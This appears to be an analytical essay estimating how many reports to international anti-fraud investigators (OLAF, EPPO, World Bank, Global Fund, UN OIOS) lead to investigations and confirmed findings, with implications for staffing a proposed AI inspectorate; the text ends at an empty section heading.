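# Anonymous tips to international investigators: how many arrive, how many hold up, and what this implies for an AI inspectorate

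## How a report becomes a finding, and which rates can be computed

International organisations employ investigators to look into fraud, corruption and misconduct in the programmes they fund and, in most cases, among their own staff. Much of this work begins with a report, which is any message alleging wrongdoing and is also called a tip, a complaint or an allegation. Reports come from employees, contractors and the public, and some are anonymous. The organisations then triage the reports, deciding which to dismiss, which to refer to another office and which to investigate.

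People who run international investigations offices have practical reasons to know how many reports arrive, how many are anonymous and how many hold up. So do people planning an AI inspectorate, a proposed international body that would check compliance with an agreement on AI, because it would need staff to read the reports it received. Published figures cover part of this, but they are easy to misread without some idea of how a report becomes a finding.

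### Four investigative bodies

The European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF, from its French initials) is a department of the European Commission that investigates fraud, corruption and other illegal activity affecting the EU's finances. EU institutions and agencies must report their suspicions to it, while companies and private citizens may. Both rules appear in the European Court of Auditors' *EU bodies fighting fraud* (2025), an audit of how the EU's anti-fraud bodies work together.

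At the World Bank, the Integrity Vice Presidency (INT) investigates fraud, corruption, collusion, coercion and obstruction in activities that the Bank supports, and the World Bank includes allegations against its own staff in that remit. INT answers to the Bank Group's President, under the oversight of the Board's Audit Committee. Staff and outsiders can use the same online form, according to the World Bank's *Why should I report a concern?*

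The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria pays for health programmes, and its Office of the Inspector General investigates abuses in them, from embezzled medical supplies to the sexual exploitation of patients and other beneficiaries. It accepts complaints from any source. The Global Fund's *Strategic Evaluation for the Office of the Inspector General* (2025), conducted by outside assessors, notes that misconduct by the Fund's own employees goes to its Chief Ethics Officer instead.

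The United Nations Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) covers the UN Secretariat, including its field missions, and some other UN entities that use its services. OIOS's *What we investigate* gives examples ranging from forged benefit claims and bribery to sexual harassment and undeclared conflicts of interest. UN staff must report possible misconduct, and anyone else may write in or call the hotline.

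All four have only administrative powers. Their investigators can read their organisation's records, interview people and, where a contract allows it, examine a contractor's books, but they cannot prosecute anybody. The UN Appeals Tribunal wrote in a 2011 judgment, which OIOS (2015) reproduces in its investigations manual, that in a disciplinary case "Liberty is not at stake." The consequences include dismissal, repayment or exclusion from future contracts. Investigators who suspect a crime can refer it to prosecutors, which in the EU often means the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO). EPPO began work in 2021, and OLAF must refer to it any suspected crime within EPPO's competence.

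### From inbox to finding

Suppose a warehouse clerk writes to one of these bodies, alleging that her employer has billed for 10,000 mosquito nets that never arrived. The first step is intake. Under the common principles of the Conference of International Investigators, a network of such offices, an office should accept every complaint, whatever its source, register it, and acknowledge it where practicable. At OIOS, staff give the clerk's letter a unique case number, record the date of receipt, and file anything else they receive about the same nets under that number.

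The next step is the preliminary assessment, a desk check that decides whether to open an investigation. OLAF calls it selection. Under the common principles, staff test a complaint for credibility, materiality and verifiability, meaning roughly whether it could be true, whether it matters enough, and whether anyone could check it. The OIOS manual sets a plainer test. The matter must fall within the office's scope, and the report must contain enough information to work with, ideally dates, places, and the names of those involved and possible witnesses. If the clerk has written only that "everyone here steals", her letter will probably fail for lack of information. If she gives the delivery date and the invoice number, somebody can compare the invoice with the warehouse records.

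OIOS staff can then do one of four things:

- open an investigation;
- refer the matter to a manager, another department or another organisation;
- suspend it while they wait for clarification;
- keep it on the register for information only.

Only the last of these is a dismissal, a decision to close a report without an investigation. A referral need not reflect badly on the report, since OIOS sometimes refers less serious matters simply to keep its limited staff free for larger risks.

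OLAF screens reports in two stages. A small team looks at everything that arrives and registers only the reports that may merit an investigation. A larger team then assesses the registered reports, normally within two months, and dismisses them, opens an investigation, transfers them to EPPO, or offers help to a national authority better placed to act. Before opening a case, OLAF is supposed to ask EPPO whether prosecutors are already looking at the same people or projects. The European Court of Auditors found four cases in which OLAF checked only after it had started, on average about a year late.

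An investigation is mostly collecting documents and interviewing witnesses. The common principles require investigators to seek corroboration and to consider evidence that clears the subject as well as evidence that incriminates them. The subject must also get a chance to explain. In the clerk's case, the employer might produce a delivery note from a second warehouse she had never heard of.

The finding then depends on the standard of proof. Under the common principles, a complaint is substantiated if the information as a whole makes it more probable than not. When a staff member could lose their job, the UN Appeals Tribunal requires clear and convincing evidence, meaning that the facts are highly probable. A case can therefore count as substantiated in an investigator's statistics and later fail before a tribunal. Two bodies that applied different standards to the same files would also report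 different results.

The last step is to refer the finding to somebody with the power to act on it. OIOS's *How we investigate* states that the office sends its results and recommendations to the Secretary-General and does not itself decide on discipline. At the World Bank, INT's cases against companies go through two tiers of review, described in *The World Bank Group* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mayer Brown. The Office of Suspension and Debarment and the Sanctions Board decide these cases. OLAF recommends measures to whoever manages the money, and the Global Fund's Inspector General agrees actions with the Fund's management. A confirmed case is therefore a finding of fact and does not mean that anyone has been punished.

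### Anonymous and confidential reports

The body that receives an anonymous report doesn't know who wrote it, while the body that receives a confidential report knows the author's name but keeps it from others. The clerk could choose either, and her choice affects what investigators can do with her letter.

OIOS keeps its sources' identities confidential, but a source who saw the events herself may be named as a witness, without being identified as the person who reported. OIOS may also reveal a source's name if safety requires it or if the source obtained the information illegally. Someone who knowingly files a false report loses the protection. Someone who makes an honest mistake or reports out of malice does not, and under the manual the motive for reporting has no bearing on the decision to investigate. A clerk in a warehouse with three employees might reasonably conclude that confidentiality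 won't hide her, and report anonymously.

Anonymity causes problems mostly during follow-up. A first message seldom contains everything an investigator needs, and the easiest way to fill a gap is to ask the person who wrote it, for example, which warehouse was involved or who signed the invoice. Investigators can't do that without a name or address. Under OIOS's manual, an anonymous report may lead to an investigation, but it must contain enough detail for independent corroboration. If there is no means of corroborating it, OIOS will not consider it receivable. OIOS can suspend a matter when further clarification is possible, so a named report with gaps could wait for an answer, but this option is largely closed when the author can't be reached.

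Hearsay can produce the same problem. If a colleague passes on the clerk's story and refuses to say where it came from, OIOS treats the report as anonymous and lists the colleague as a possible witness.

Investigators can sometimes contact people who report anonymously, and the bodies try to make this possible. INT reviews complaints from people who withhold their names, but the World Bank asks them for at least an email address. UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, which relies on OIOS for its investigations, asks anonymous complainants to consider leaving a means of contact under an alias. Someone who does so can answer questions for months while remaining anonymous. A single figure for "anonymous reports" may therefore combine reports from people who can answer follow-up questions with reports from people who can't, and I expect the second group to fail the desk check more often.

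### The rates

Four terms cover most of what can be computed from the published counts. Dismissal is the one defined above. The other three are fractions:

- opening rate = investigations opened ÷ reports received
- substantiation rate = investigations that confirm wrongdoing, in whole or in part ÷ investigations closed
- yield = confirmed cases ÷ all reports received

Suppose, as an invented example, that a body receives 1,000 reports, registers 260 of them, investigates 45 and confirms wrongdoing in 23. The opening rate is 45 ÷ 1,000, or 4.5%. Once all 45 investigations have closed, the substantiation rate is 23 ÷ 45, or 51%, and the yield is 23 ÷ 1,000, or 2.3%. For a single group of reports followed to the end, the yield equals the opening rate multiplied by the substantiation rate (4.5% × 51% ≈ 2.3%).

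The same body could thus correctly announce either that half of its cases proved justified or that about one report in 43 did. The first figure, the substantiation rate, covers only the cases that survived the desk check, so it depends heavily on how strict that check was. If the body had opened only its 20 strongest files and confirmed 16, its substantiation rate would have risen to 80% and its yield would have fallen to 1.6%, even though the reports were the same.

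Yield counts the 955 reports that the body did not investigate as if none were true. Some went to other offices, which may have confirmed them, and others were too vague to check but may still have been true. The 2.3% is therefore best read as a minimum for the share of reports that were true.

### Two traps in the counting

Annual reports typically give the number of reports received and the number of investigations closed in a year. These are different groups of cases, so dividing one number by the other does not give a valid rate. OIOS's investigations took 11.4 months on average in the year to June 2025, so many of those it closed that year must have begun with reports from the year before.

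The error is small unless the number of reports changes a lot from year to year. If the invented body closes each investigation in the year after the report arrived, then in the second year it closes the 45 investigations left over from year one and confirms 23. Suppose reports double to 2,000 that year. The new reports could be exactly as good as the old ones, with 46 confirmed cases to come, but dividing 23 by 2,000 gives a yield of 1.15%, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the quality of reports has collapsed. Had reports halved to 500, the same division would have given 4.6%, an equally spurious improvement.

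A sound rate follows one group of reports to its outcomes. The main table in OIOS's *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2025) gives completed investigations, and a note beneath it traces the year's incoming reports to assignment, referral, filing or continuing review. The note gives enough information to calculate an opening rate, or something very close to it. Dividing the table's total by the note's total would mix two groups. The reporting periods also complicate matters, because OIOS counts its peacekeeping work by calendar year and everything else from July to June.

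Following one group of reports to the end takes a long time, however. When the European Court of Auditors traced the reports that OLAF had registered from 2022 to 2024, well over half of the resulting investigations were still running at the end of 2024. An early count can also mislead if weak cases close fastest. Suppose that 15 of the invented body's 45 investigations have closed by the first December and 4 of them confirmed wrongdoing. The substantiation rate is then 27%, but it will be 51% once all 45 have closed. A substantiation rate based on all the cases closed in a given year is therefore often better, because its numerator and denominator come from the same closed cases.

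The second trap is that investigative bodies differ in what they count as a report. A public web form also collects spam, grievances that belong elsewhere and several versions of the same story. One body may count every message, while another counts only those that pass an initial screening. OLAF's registered reports include only those that pass. EPPO registers everything that official bodies send but filters what comes from private parties. In the invented example, two of the three rates change by a factor of almost four depending on which count is used as the starting point.

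| Starting point | Opening rate | Substantiation rate | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 reports received | 4.5% | 51% | 2.3% |
| The 260 registered reports | 17.3% | 51% | 8.8% |

Messages outside a body's mandate cause the same problem. OIOS's total includes reports that it redirects to organisations outside the Secretariat. An office that did the same work but turned such messages away before counting them would have a higher opening rate.

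Duplicates are harder to correct for. OIOS assigns one number per matter, so ten letters about the same nets should become one case, at least when staff notice the connection. EU agencies must report to both OLAF and EPPO, but the two offices' case systems are not linked and share no common identifier, and the European Court of Auditors could not determine how many allegations had reached both. Adding the two offices' totals therefore counts some allegations twice.

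Some investigations start without a message from anyone. OLAF generates allegations from its own data analysis and on-the-spot checks, and OIOS opens cases based on audits and press coverage. Suppose 9 of the invented body's 45 investigations had begun that way, and all 1,000 of its reports were messages from people. Then 36 investigations would have come from those messages, and the opening rate would be 3.6% instead of 4.5%.

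## The European Anti-Fraud Office's caseload

The invented body in the previous section is roughly OLAF at one-thirteenth of its size. OLAF's actual figures come from the European Court of Auditors, which counted the reports OLAF received from 2022 to 2024 and what had happened to them by the end of 2024. The auditors had no access to OLAF's case management system and worked from extracts that OLAF supplied. The invented body also had 23 confirmed cases, but OLAF's figures include no equivalent number.

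### From 12,959 reports to 564 investigations

OLAF received 5,567 reports in 2022, 3,548 in 2023 and 3,844 in 2024, a total of 12,959, or a little over 4,300 a year on average. A team of four looked at them first and registered 3,317, or 26%. The other 9,642 went no further at OLAF.

A second team, of 26 people, assessed the registered reports. By the end of 2024 the results were as follows.

| Outcome | Reports | Share of registered | Average assessment |
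|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 2,314 | 70% | 57 days |
| OLAF investigation opened | 564 | 17% | 61 days |
| Transferred to EPPO | 162 | 5% | 68 days |
| Coordination or assistance | 142 | 4% | not given |
| Still under assessment | 135 | 4% | not applicable |

In the 142 coordination or assistance cases, OLAF left the investigation to others and offered help.

The opening rate is therefore 4.4% of all reports received (564 ÷ 12,959) or 17% of registered reports (564 ÷ 3,317). The 4.4% rate is more useful for estimating how many investigations a given volume of incoming reports will produce. Including the transfers and assistance cases, which OLAF also thought merited someone's attention, gives 868 reports, or 6.7% of those received.

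The auditors say the 2,314 dismissed reports lacked sufficient evidence to open an investigation, which does not mean they were false. Some dismissals were closer to referrals. The Supervisory Committee of OLAF (2025), an independent panel that monitors OLAF's investigations, examined 20 harassment complaints that OLAF had dismissed. OLAF normally investigates senior officials itself and leaves complaints about ordinary staff and middle managers to the institution where they work, if that institution can run a proper inquiry. When OLAF leaves a complaint to an institution, it forwards the information and records a dismissal.

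Most of the staff time goes into the second stage. Each of the four screeners handled about 1,080 reports a year, or about five per working day, assuming a 220-day working year. Each of the 26 assessors handled about 43, which leaves at most five working days per file. Both teams presumably had other work too, so the actual time spent per report would be lower. The average assessment still lasted 58 days, so a file must spend most of that time waiting in a queue or for somebody to answer a question.

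OLAF took nearly as long to dismiss a report (57 days) as to open an investigation (61 days). A weak report that survives the first screening therefore takes about as much of its time as a strong one, and there are four times as many weak ones. Transfers to EPPO were the slowest. Half took longer than the permitted two months, 19 took more than 100 days, and one took 256. Writing the formal crime report that EPPO requires added another 17 days on average.

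### Why there is no substantiation rate

By the end of 2024 OLAF had completed 197 of the 564 investigations and discontinued 11. The other 356, or 63%, were still running.

The European Court of Auditors also found that 163 investigations from this group had led to recommendations, for example to recover money or to bar a company from EU funding. The final share could be anywhere from 29% to 92%, depending on how the 356 unfinished investigations end. It will be 29% (163 ÷ 564) if none of them leads to a recommendation, and 92% if all of them do. Dividing 163 by 197 gives 83%, but that is not a reliable estimate of the share of cases OLAF confirms, because it leaves out the unfinished investigations. The 29% and 92% limits hold only if the 163 investigations had already ended, which the auditors do not state.

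EPPO's data give an idea of how badly an early count can mislead. Of the investigations that began with reports from 2022 and that EPPO had either taken to court or discontinued by the end of 2024, 39% had gone to court (158 of 405). The share was 24% for reports from 2023 and 5% for reports from 2024. It is probably lower for newer reports because weak cases close first, as in the invented example. The quality of reports surely did not fall by seven-eighths in two years.

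At OLAF the bias may run the other way, because one group of quicker cases was also successful. OLAF sometimes investigates the same facts as EPPO, to protect the EU's money while the prosecutors pursue the criminals. According to OLAF's Supervisory Committee, these "complementary investigations" averaged 12 months in 2024, against 24 months for OLAF's other investigations, and all 20 that closed that year ended in recommendations. The effect on the 83% is probably small, though, because only 17 of the 197 completed investigations were complementary.

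A recommendation from OLAF also does not necessarily confirm fraud, because OLAF can recommend recovery for an irregularity, meaning any breach of the rules that harms the EU budget, whether or not anybody intended it. In one case from the annual report for 2025 (OLAF, 2026), somebody alleged that a Spanish entity had tailored a training contract to one bidder. Investigators found that the technical specifications mirrored the winning company's products and recommended recovering €266,000. This confirmed the allegation without settling whether anyone committed a crime. The allegation counts as substantiated under the definition used here, but a prosecutor could count the same case as a failure.

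### The prosecutors' caseload

EPPO received slightly more reports than OLAF over the same three years and opened almost six times as many investigations.

| 2022–2024 | OLAF | EPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 12,959 | 14,052 |
| Reports registered | 3,317 (26%) | 5,573 (40%) |
| Private parties' share of registered reports | 55% | 10% |
| Dismissed after registration | 2,314 | 1,949 |
| Reports that led to an investigation | 564 | 3,277 |
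| Opening rate, all reports | 4.4% | 23% |
| Opening rate, registered reports | 17% | 59% |

Much of the difference comes from who reports to each office. National authorities such as police, tax and customs offices supply 91% of EPPO's registered reports from non-private sources. They are legally required to report, and they use a standard form that covers the facts, the estimated damage and the suspects. The European Court of Auditors found that EPPO began 54% of its investigations within five days of receiving the report, which would be hard to do with a letter from an unknown sender. EPPO also has less discretion than OLAF, since it must investigate whenever there are reasonable grounds to believe that somebody has committed a crime within its remit.

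The 10% may understate how much EPPO relies on private individuals. A company employee might tell the local police about a fraud, and the police might then report it to EPPO, which would record the source as official. EPPO's data do not distinguish between what the authorities discovered themselves and what somebody told them.

EPPO registers a much smaller share of the reports it gets directly from private parties than its overall figures suggest. It registers every official report, and 5,004 of its registered reports did not come from private parties, so private parties must have sent roughly 9,048 of the 14,052 reports. That is a three-year average of 64%. EPPO registered 569 of these private reports, or about 6%. VATupdate's *EPPO cases surge in 2024* (2025), a news summary written partly with AI, puts the private share of that year's reports at over 70%. It is a weak source, but its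 figure is consistent with the three-year average.

For OLAF, we can calculate only a lower limit on the share of private reports it registered, because the reports it screens also include official ones. At least 1,500 came from other sources, so private parties sent at most 11,459. OLAF registered 1,817 of these, or at least 16%. The difference between this and EPPO's 6% may partly reflect the two offices' remits. EPPO deals only with crimes against the EU's financial interests, while OLAF also takes irregularities and misconduct by EU staff, so a report from the public is more likely to fall within OLAF's remit.

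Reports to EPPO rose from 4,187 to 6,547 in 2024. Registrations rose by only 305, from 1,877 to 2,182, so about one in eight of the additional reports passed the first screening. The number that led to investigations fell from 1,220 to 1,196, although EPPO had yet to decide on 312 of the 2024 reports. The extra 2,360 reports mainly meant more reading for the five people in EPPO's central office who screen private reports. Each of them handled about 600 a year over the three years, and a European Prosecutor then had to validate their decisions.

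### Reports that reach both offices

Double reporting is compulsory for EU bodies and optional for private parties. The sender has to use two different reporting systems, and both offices have to assess the same report.

Most reports from EU bodies do not appear in the records of both OLAF and EPPO. OLAF registered 1,026 reports from EU bodies in the three years, and EPPO received 321. The European Court of Auditors criticised the European Commission for not analysing this gap of about three to one. These totals include reports the two offices sent each other, with 257 going from EPPO to OLAF and 196 from OLAF to EPPO. Without them, the gap widens to about six to one, as the other EU bodies sent 769 reports to OLAF and 125 to EPPO. At most about 125 of those bodies' reports can therefore have gone separately to both offices.

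The auditors thought that innocent reasons might explain part of the difference but not all of it. An EU body may ask OLAF to assess a suspicion on its behalf before anyone involves the prosecutors. Denmark, Hungary and Ireland do not take part in EPPO, so fraud there usually belongs with OLAF, as does non-criminal staff misconduct.

The extent of double reporting by private parties is much harder to judge. OLAF sometimes asks EPPO whether it already knows about a matter, and did so for 62 of the reports it dismissed. EPPO had already received 22 of them, about a third. OLAF presumably asked when an overlap seemed likely, so the share is probably lower among the 2,252 reports it dismissed without asking.

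### The 2025 figures

OLAF received 4,961 reports in 2025, which it calls "pieces of information". It concluded 1,142 selections, opened 254 investigations and closed 209, and had 414 under way.

OLAF opened 254 investigations, which is 5.1% of the 4,961 reports, or about one in 20. Dividing by 1,142 instead gives 22%, but that figure counts finished selections. A selection is a preliminary assessment, which OLAF carries out only on information "of potential investigative interest", so the 1,142 cover only reports that had passed the first screening, including some that must have arrived late in 2024. The press release from OLAF (2026) lists the 1,142 among the key figures and leaves out the 4,961. Wahl (2026), in *The OLAF Report 2025*, accordingly wrote that OLAF had opened 254 investigations after analysing over 1,140 reports.

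These fractions compare reports and investigations from slightly different periods. This causes only a small error in the opening rates, because an assessment takes about two months. The table below combines the 2025 figures with the auditors' intake counts for 2023 and 2024, the 2024 figures from OLAF's previous annual report, and the 2023 investigation counts from The Brussels Times' *Over €1 billion of public money misspent last year* (2024).

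| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 3,548 | 3,844 | 4,961 |
| Preliminary assessments concluded | not given | 1,138 | 1,142 |
| Investigations opened | 190 | 230 | 254 |
| Investigations closed | 265 | 246 | 209 |
| Opened ÷ received | 5.4% | 6.0% | 5.1% |

OLAF wrote that the quantity and quality of incoming information were rising steadily. The quantity has risen since 2023, though it was higher in 2022. OLAF also noted more information from private sources, often with detailed and substantiated claims, mainly about customs, VAT and online trade. It gave no numbers for this, and the table offers only modest support. If OLAF counted the same way in both years, it received 1,117 more reports in 2025 than in 2024 but concluded only four more assessments. Either the additional reports were mostly weak, or the assessment team was already at capacity and the screeners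 became stricter. The share of assessments that led to an investigation rose from 20% to 22%, which could reflect stricter screening or better reports.

Reports from professionals do not necessarily lead to investigations much more often. In 2025 OLAF assessed 16 matters reported by the European Court of Auditors and opened investigations into four. That is 25%, compared with 22% for all assessments, but 16 cases are too few for a firm comparison.

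The table also shows a backlog beginning to form. OLAF closed more investigations than it opened in 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 it opened 45 more than it closed. At 209 closures a year, the 414 open investigations would take about two years to close. In a steady caseload, dividing the number of open cases by the number closed each year gives the average duration, and the result here is close to the 24 months that OLAF's Supervisory Committee reported for investigations other than complementary ones. EPPO's caseload is much larger, with 3,602 active investigations at the end of 2025, 35% more than a year earlier, according to Agence Europe's *European Public Prosecutor’s Office was investigating fraud worth €67 billion* (2026).

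Some OLAF investigations last much longer than average. OLAF must explain to its Supervisory Committee why any investigation has lasted more than 12 months, and in 2024 it did so for 333. Of these, 49% had lasted more than 24 months and 16% more than 36. According to the annual report, the share of ongoing investigations that had lasted more than 20 months ranged from 21% to 38% between 2021 and 2025.

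The Committee read the files of 52 investigations that had passed the three-year mark. OLAF had cited the complexity of the matter in 85% of cases, but in 47 of the 52 files the Committee found periods in which nothing happened. Most of these breaks lasted three to eight months, but four files contained breaks of 16 to 23 months. The Committee considered the breaks justified in almost 70% of cases. In the rest, a recurring cause was the lead investigator's long absence. The length of an investigation thus depends partly on how many staff an office has available, and OLAF has lost 110 permanent posts in 15 years.

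According to the 2025 report, OLAF closed 209 investigations and issued 216 recommendations. These totals don't show how many investigations ended without a recommendation, because a single investigation can produce several, for instance one to recover the money and another to the national prosecutor. For some areas of its work, OLAF charts the cases that ended with a recommendation, but those charts leave out funds that EU institutions manage directly.

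### Anonymous reports

OLAF accepts anonymous reports but does not appear to publish how many it receives. Its annual report mentions them only in passing, as one end of a range from "an anonymous short email" to a complete legal dossier from a partner authority. OLAF's *Statistical annex* lists 20 tables for the 2025 report, none of them about anonymity. The closest one breaks down incoming information by source, but only into public and private. The European Court of Auditors also sorted reports by type of sender, but did not separate named senders from anonymous ones.

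Ministries and EU agencies identify themselves when they file reports, so nearly all anonymous reports should be among the private ones, and the private share sets an upper limit on the anonymous share. On that assumption, at most 55% of the reports that OLAF registered from 2022 to 2024 were anonymous, and at most 10% of those that EPPO registered. The limit is much higher for all reports received, at up to 88% for OLAF and about 64% for EPPO, because private reports are the most likely to fail the first screening.

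## The complaint records of the World Bank and the Global Fund

The Global Fund's Inspector General publishes a substantiation rate, which OLAF's records lack, and sets a target for it. The World Bank does not appear to publish a rate for its main caseload, but it does publish how many reports pass the first screening each year, a figure the Global Fund leaves out. Both bodies call the messages they receive complaints.

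### Reports to the Global Fund

The number of reports to the Inspector General rose every year from 2020 to 2024 and then fell. The report counts and all 2025 figures below come from the Global Fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), and the investigation figures for earlier years come from its *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 207 | 301 | 358 | 443 | 531 | 416 |
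| Investigations opened | not given | not given | 74 | 32 | 26 | 25 |
| Investigations closed | not given | not given | 69 | 56 | 45 | 27 |
| Substantiation rate | not given | not given | not given | 46% | 64% | 52% |
| Opened ÷ received | – | – | 21% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

The 74 for 2022 needs some caution because it comes from the data behind a chart of the caseload. It does fit the other numbers there, since 78 cases at the start of the year, plus 74, minus 69 closed, leaves the 83 carried into 2023. The substantiation rate for 2024 also needs caution, because the Inspector General gave it as 67%, or 29 cases, but 29 out of 45 is 64%. The office may have left out two closed cases, since 29 out of 43 would be 67%.

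Reports fell by 22% in 2025, with the decline starting in March. The Inspector General thought the likely cause was disrupted funding across global health. Four countries that usually account for a large share of reports produced notably fewer. Whistleblowers and the Fund's Secretariat also reported less, which the office attributed to reduced contact with the countries. Reports from implementers (the organisations that run the programmes) and from the partners who check their work on site held steady.

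This explanation is plausible, partly because the office also had less contact with countries. It paused its country audits early in the year and held only 4 awareness events about reporting wrongdoing, down from 15 in 2024. It had also seen a similar dip early in the pandemic. If that dip lowered the 2020 count, the growth from 207 to 531 is steeper than the underlying trend.

A year earlier the Inspector General had warned that cuts in aid would probably lead to more fraud, because fewer people would be checking and more would be under financial pressure. Reports then fell in the year when she expected wrongdoing to rise. We don't know whether it did, but if so, the number of reports moved in the opposite direction. The number of reports seems to depend a good deal on whether there is anybody to report to.

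### The three intake tests

The office assesses every allegation for credibility, verifiability and materiality, and generally investigates those that pass all three tests and fall within its mandate. The warehouse clerk's letter about the 10,000 missing mosquito nets shows how the tests differ.

Her story is credible if the Global Fund paid for nets in her district that year. If it had never funded any nets there, the letter would probably go no further. The story is verifiable if the invoices and warehouse records still exist. It is material if the loss is serious enough to justify an investigation, as the loss of ten thousand nets probably would be and the loss of one box probably would not.

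In 2025 the office confirmed a case similar to hers, in which a sub-recipient (an organisation that gets Global Fund money through the main grant holder) had embezzled surplus bed nets and falsified payment records.

Materiality can't be judged by money alone. In another confirmed case, a senior official demanded sex from young women in return for vocational training and other benefits, a harm that can't be measured in money. The sums involved can also be small. In a third case, vendors forged a performance guarantee worth US$27,500 and misrepresented their engineering staff to win a tender.

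Investigators may still be unable to verify some matters after a case has opened. In Malawi, they found that a grant holder's finance staff had made fraudulent payments and that a vehicle supplier had issued fake invoices during a mosquito-spraying campaign. They also looked at other spending on vehicle hire, but the records were too poor for them to determine whether it complied with the rules.

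Only the credibility test concerns whether a report is true, and the Global Fund does not publish how many reports fail each test. Roughly 390 of the 416 reports in 2025 led to no investigation that year, and outsiders can't tell how many of those the office disbelieved, how many it considered too small or too vague, and how many were for someone else to handle.

Triage took an average of 50 days in 2025, within the 60-day target. If those are calendar days, about 57 reports were being assessed at any one time (416 × 50 ÷ 365). In 2024, triage averaged 48 days, and the office received 531 new reports and completed 530 assessments. It kept pace that year only by adding people to the intake team, partly with temporary money from the Fund's COVID-19 programme.

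In 2025 the office also introduced AI tools that summarise documents and help assess incoming reports. The Inspector General wrote of measurable efficiency gains, but the average triage time rose by two days even though there were 115 fewer reports. The office had also shrunk from 57 full-time staff to 52, so the tools may have made up for some of the lost capacity.

### From 416 reports to 14 confirmed cases

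The annual report for 2025 gives two different counts of the investigations opened and closed that year. The main text lists 25 opened and 27 closed. According to the annex on performance targets, the office closed 23 of the 40 cases left over from 2024 and 6 of the 27 opened in 2025, for a total of 29 closed. Both versions end the year with 38 open cases (40 + 25 − 27 and 40 + 27 − 29). The simplest explanation is that the main text omits two cases that were opened and closed during the year.

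The opening rate is therefore 6.0% (25 ÷ 416) or 6.5% (27 ÷ 416). Two of the 25 cases came from a pilot review in which the office searched for integrity risks in procurement. Without them the rate is 5.5% (23 ÷ 416).

Of the 27 closed cases, the office confirmed 14 in whole or in part, which gives the 52% in the table. If it closed 29 and confirmed neither of the other two, the rate would be 48%.

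Dividing the 14 confirmed cases by 416 gives a yield of 3.4%, but most of those cases must have begun with reports from earlier years. A three-year rate has the same problem. From 2023 to 2025 the office received 1,390 reports and confirmed about 69 cases, or 5.0%, but it closed 128 investigations and opened only 83. It was clearing a backlog from 2021 and 2022, when it opened cases more freely, so the 5.0% includes cases that began with older reports.

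Multiplying the two rates avoids this. The 83 investigations opened are 6.0% of the reports received, and the office confirmed 54% of the investigations it closed (69 of 128), so about 3.2% of reports, or one in 31, should lead to a confirmed case. This assumes that the newer investigations will be confirmed at about the same rate as the older ones.

### The missed target

The Global Fund aimed to confirm 70% of cases in 2025, and the Inspector General had expected to reach that target. She attributed the actual rate of 52% to the closure of cases that predated improvements in intake. The office had begun to screen more strictly and so opened fewer investigations, and some of the cases it closed in 2025 would presumably not have passed the stricter screening.

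This is arithmetically possible. The office carried ten cases from 2021 and 2022 into 2025 and expected to close them all by mid-year. If seven of the 13 unconfirmed cases were among these ten, leaving them out would give 14 confirmed cases out of 20, exactly 70%.

The 2024 results make this explanation less convincing, though. More than half of the cases closed that year also dated from 2021 and 2022, yet 64% were substantiated. In 2025, at most ten of the 27 closed cases were old, but the rate was 52%. Chance may be a better explanation, because with so few cases the rate could easily vary this much without any change in how the office works. Meeting the target in 2025 would have taken 19 substantiated cases instead of 14.

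The office has kept the 70% target for 2026, although a higher substantiation rate need not mean better triage.

### How long the Global Fund's cases take

Investigations that ended without a published report took 14.8 months on average in 2025, just over the target of 14. Those that led to publication took 33 months to reach a draft, against a target of 20. The Inspector General blamed a few outliers, in which investigators had to widen the scope or spent a long time consulting the Secretariat at the end.

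She described the 14.8 months as an improvement on 15.7 and 22.1 months in previous years. In the 2024 annual report, however, the 15.7 months is a three-year average for all closed cases, including published ones, and the 22.1 months is the time that published cases took to reach the draft stage, so neither is directly comparable with the 14.8 months. The 22.1 months is more comparable with the new figure of 33, which suggests that published cases have become slower.

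In the cases published in 2024, the stages after the investigation, such as due process and consultation, took 41% of the total time. The time spent on them had risen by 23% in a year.

Most people whose report leads to an investigation can therefore expect a result after about a year and a half, including triage. A case that ends in publication takes closer to three years.

### The World Bank's caseload

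The World Bank receives about ten times as many reports as the Global Fund. The Bank's fiscal 2025 ran from July 2024 to June 2025. The table combines figures from the World Bank (2021) for fiscal 2020, i-AML's reposted summary, *2022 World Bank Group Sanctions System Annual Report*, for fiscal 2022, and Mayer Brown for fiscal 2024 and 2025.

| Fiscal year | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
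| Reports received | 2,958 | 3,380 | 4,984 | 4,268 |
| Passed the first screening | 429 | 330 | 354 | 371 |
| Investigations opened | 46 | 48 | 56 | 65 |
| Investigations completed | not given | 31 | 61 | 54 |
| Passed ÷ received | 14.5% | 9.8% | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| Opened ÷ passed | 11% | 15% | 16% | 18% |
| Opened ÷ received | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.5% |

The second row shows new "preliminary investigations" for fiscal 2020 and 2022 and "actionable complaints" for fiscal 2024 and 2025. The two labels probably describe much the same stage, but the World Bank may have changed its definition along with the label. The investigations are all "external", meaning they concern companies and individuals involved in Bank-financed projects, not the Bank's own staff.

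Counts for fiscal 2021 and 2023 are missing. Low, Benitez and Yue (2021) wrote that reports rose significantly in fiscal 2021 while enforcement declined slightly, but gave no count. The newest of the World Bank's *Annual Reports* covers fiscal 2025. It came out in December 2025, according to the World Bank's *Sanctions Board Insights* (2026), so the fiscal 2026 report is probably a few months away.

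Of every 1,000 reports the World Bank received in fiscal 2025, about 913 stopped at the first screening, about 72 passed it but did not lead to an investigation, and 15 did. The World Bank thus opened an investigation for about one report in 66, compared with one in 23 at OLAF. The two bodies differ only at the first screening, where the World Bank let 9% of reports through and OLAF 26%. Both then opened investigations into about the same share of the remaining reports.

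Changes in the number of reports have had little effect on the number of investigations. Between fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2024, reports rose by 68%, but the number that passed the first screening fell from 429 to 354, and investigations rose only from 46 to 56. In fiscal 2025, reports fell by 14% and investigations rose to 65. Mayer Brown's introduction mentions "higher complaint volumes" that year, but its own counts show 716 fewer reports than the year before. The extra reports before fiscal 2025 may have been weak, as most of the additional reports to EPPO in 2024 seem to have been. INT may also have only enough investigators for about 50 or 60 new cases a year and pick the best from the reports it receives.

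### A substitute for the World Bank's substantiation rate

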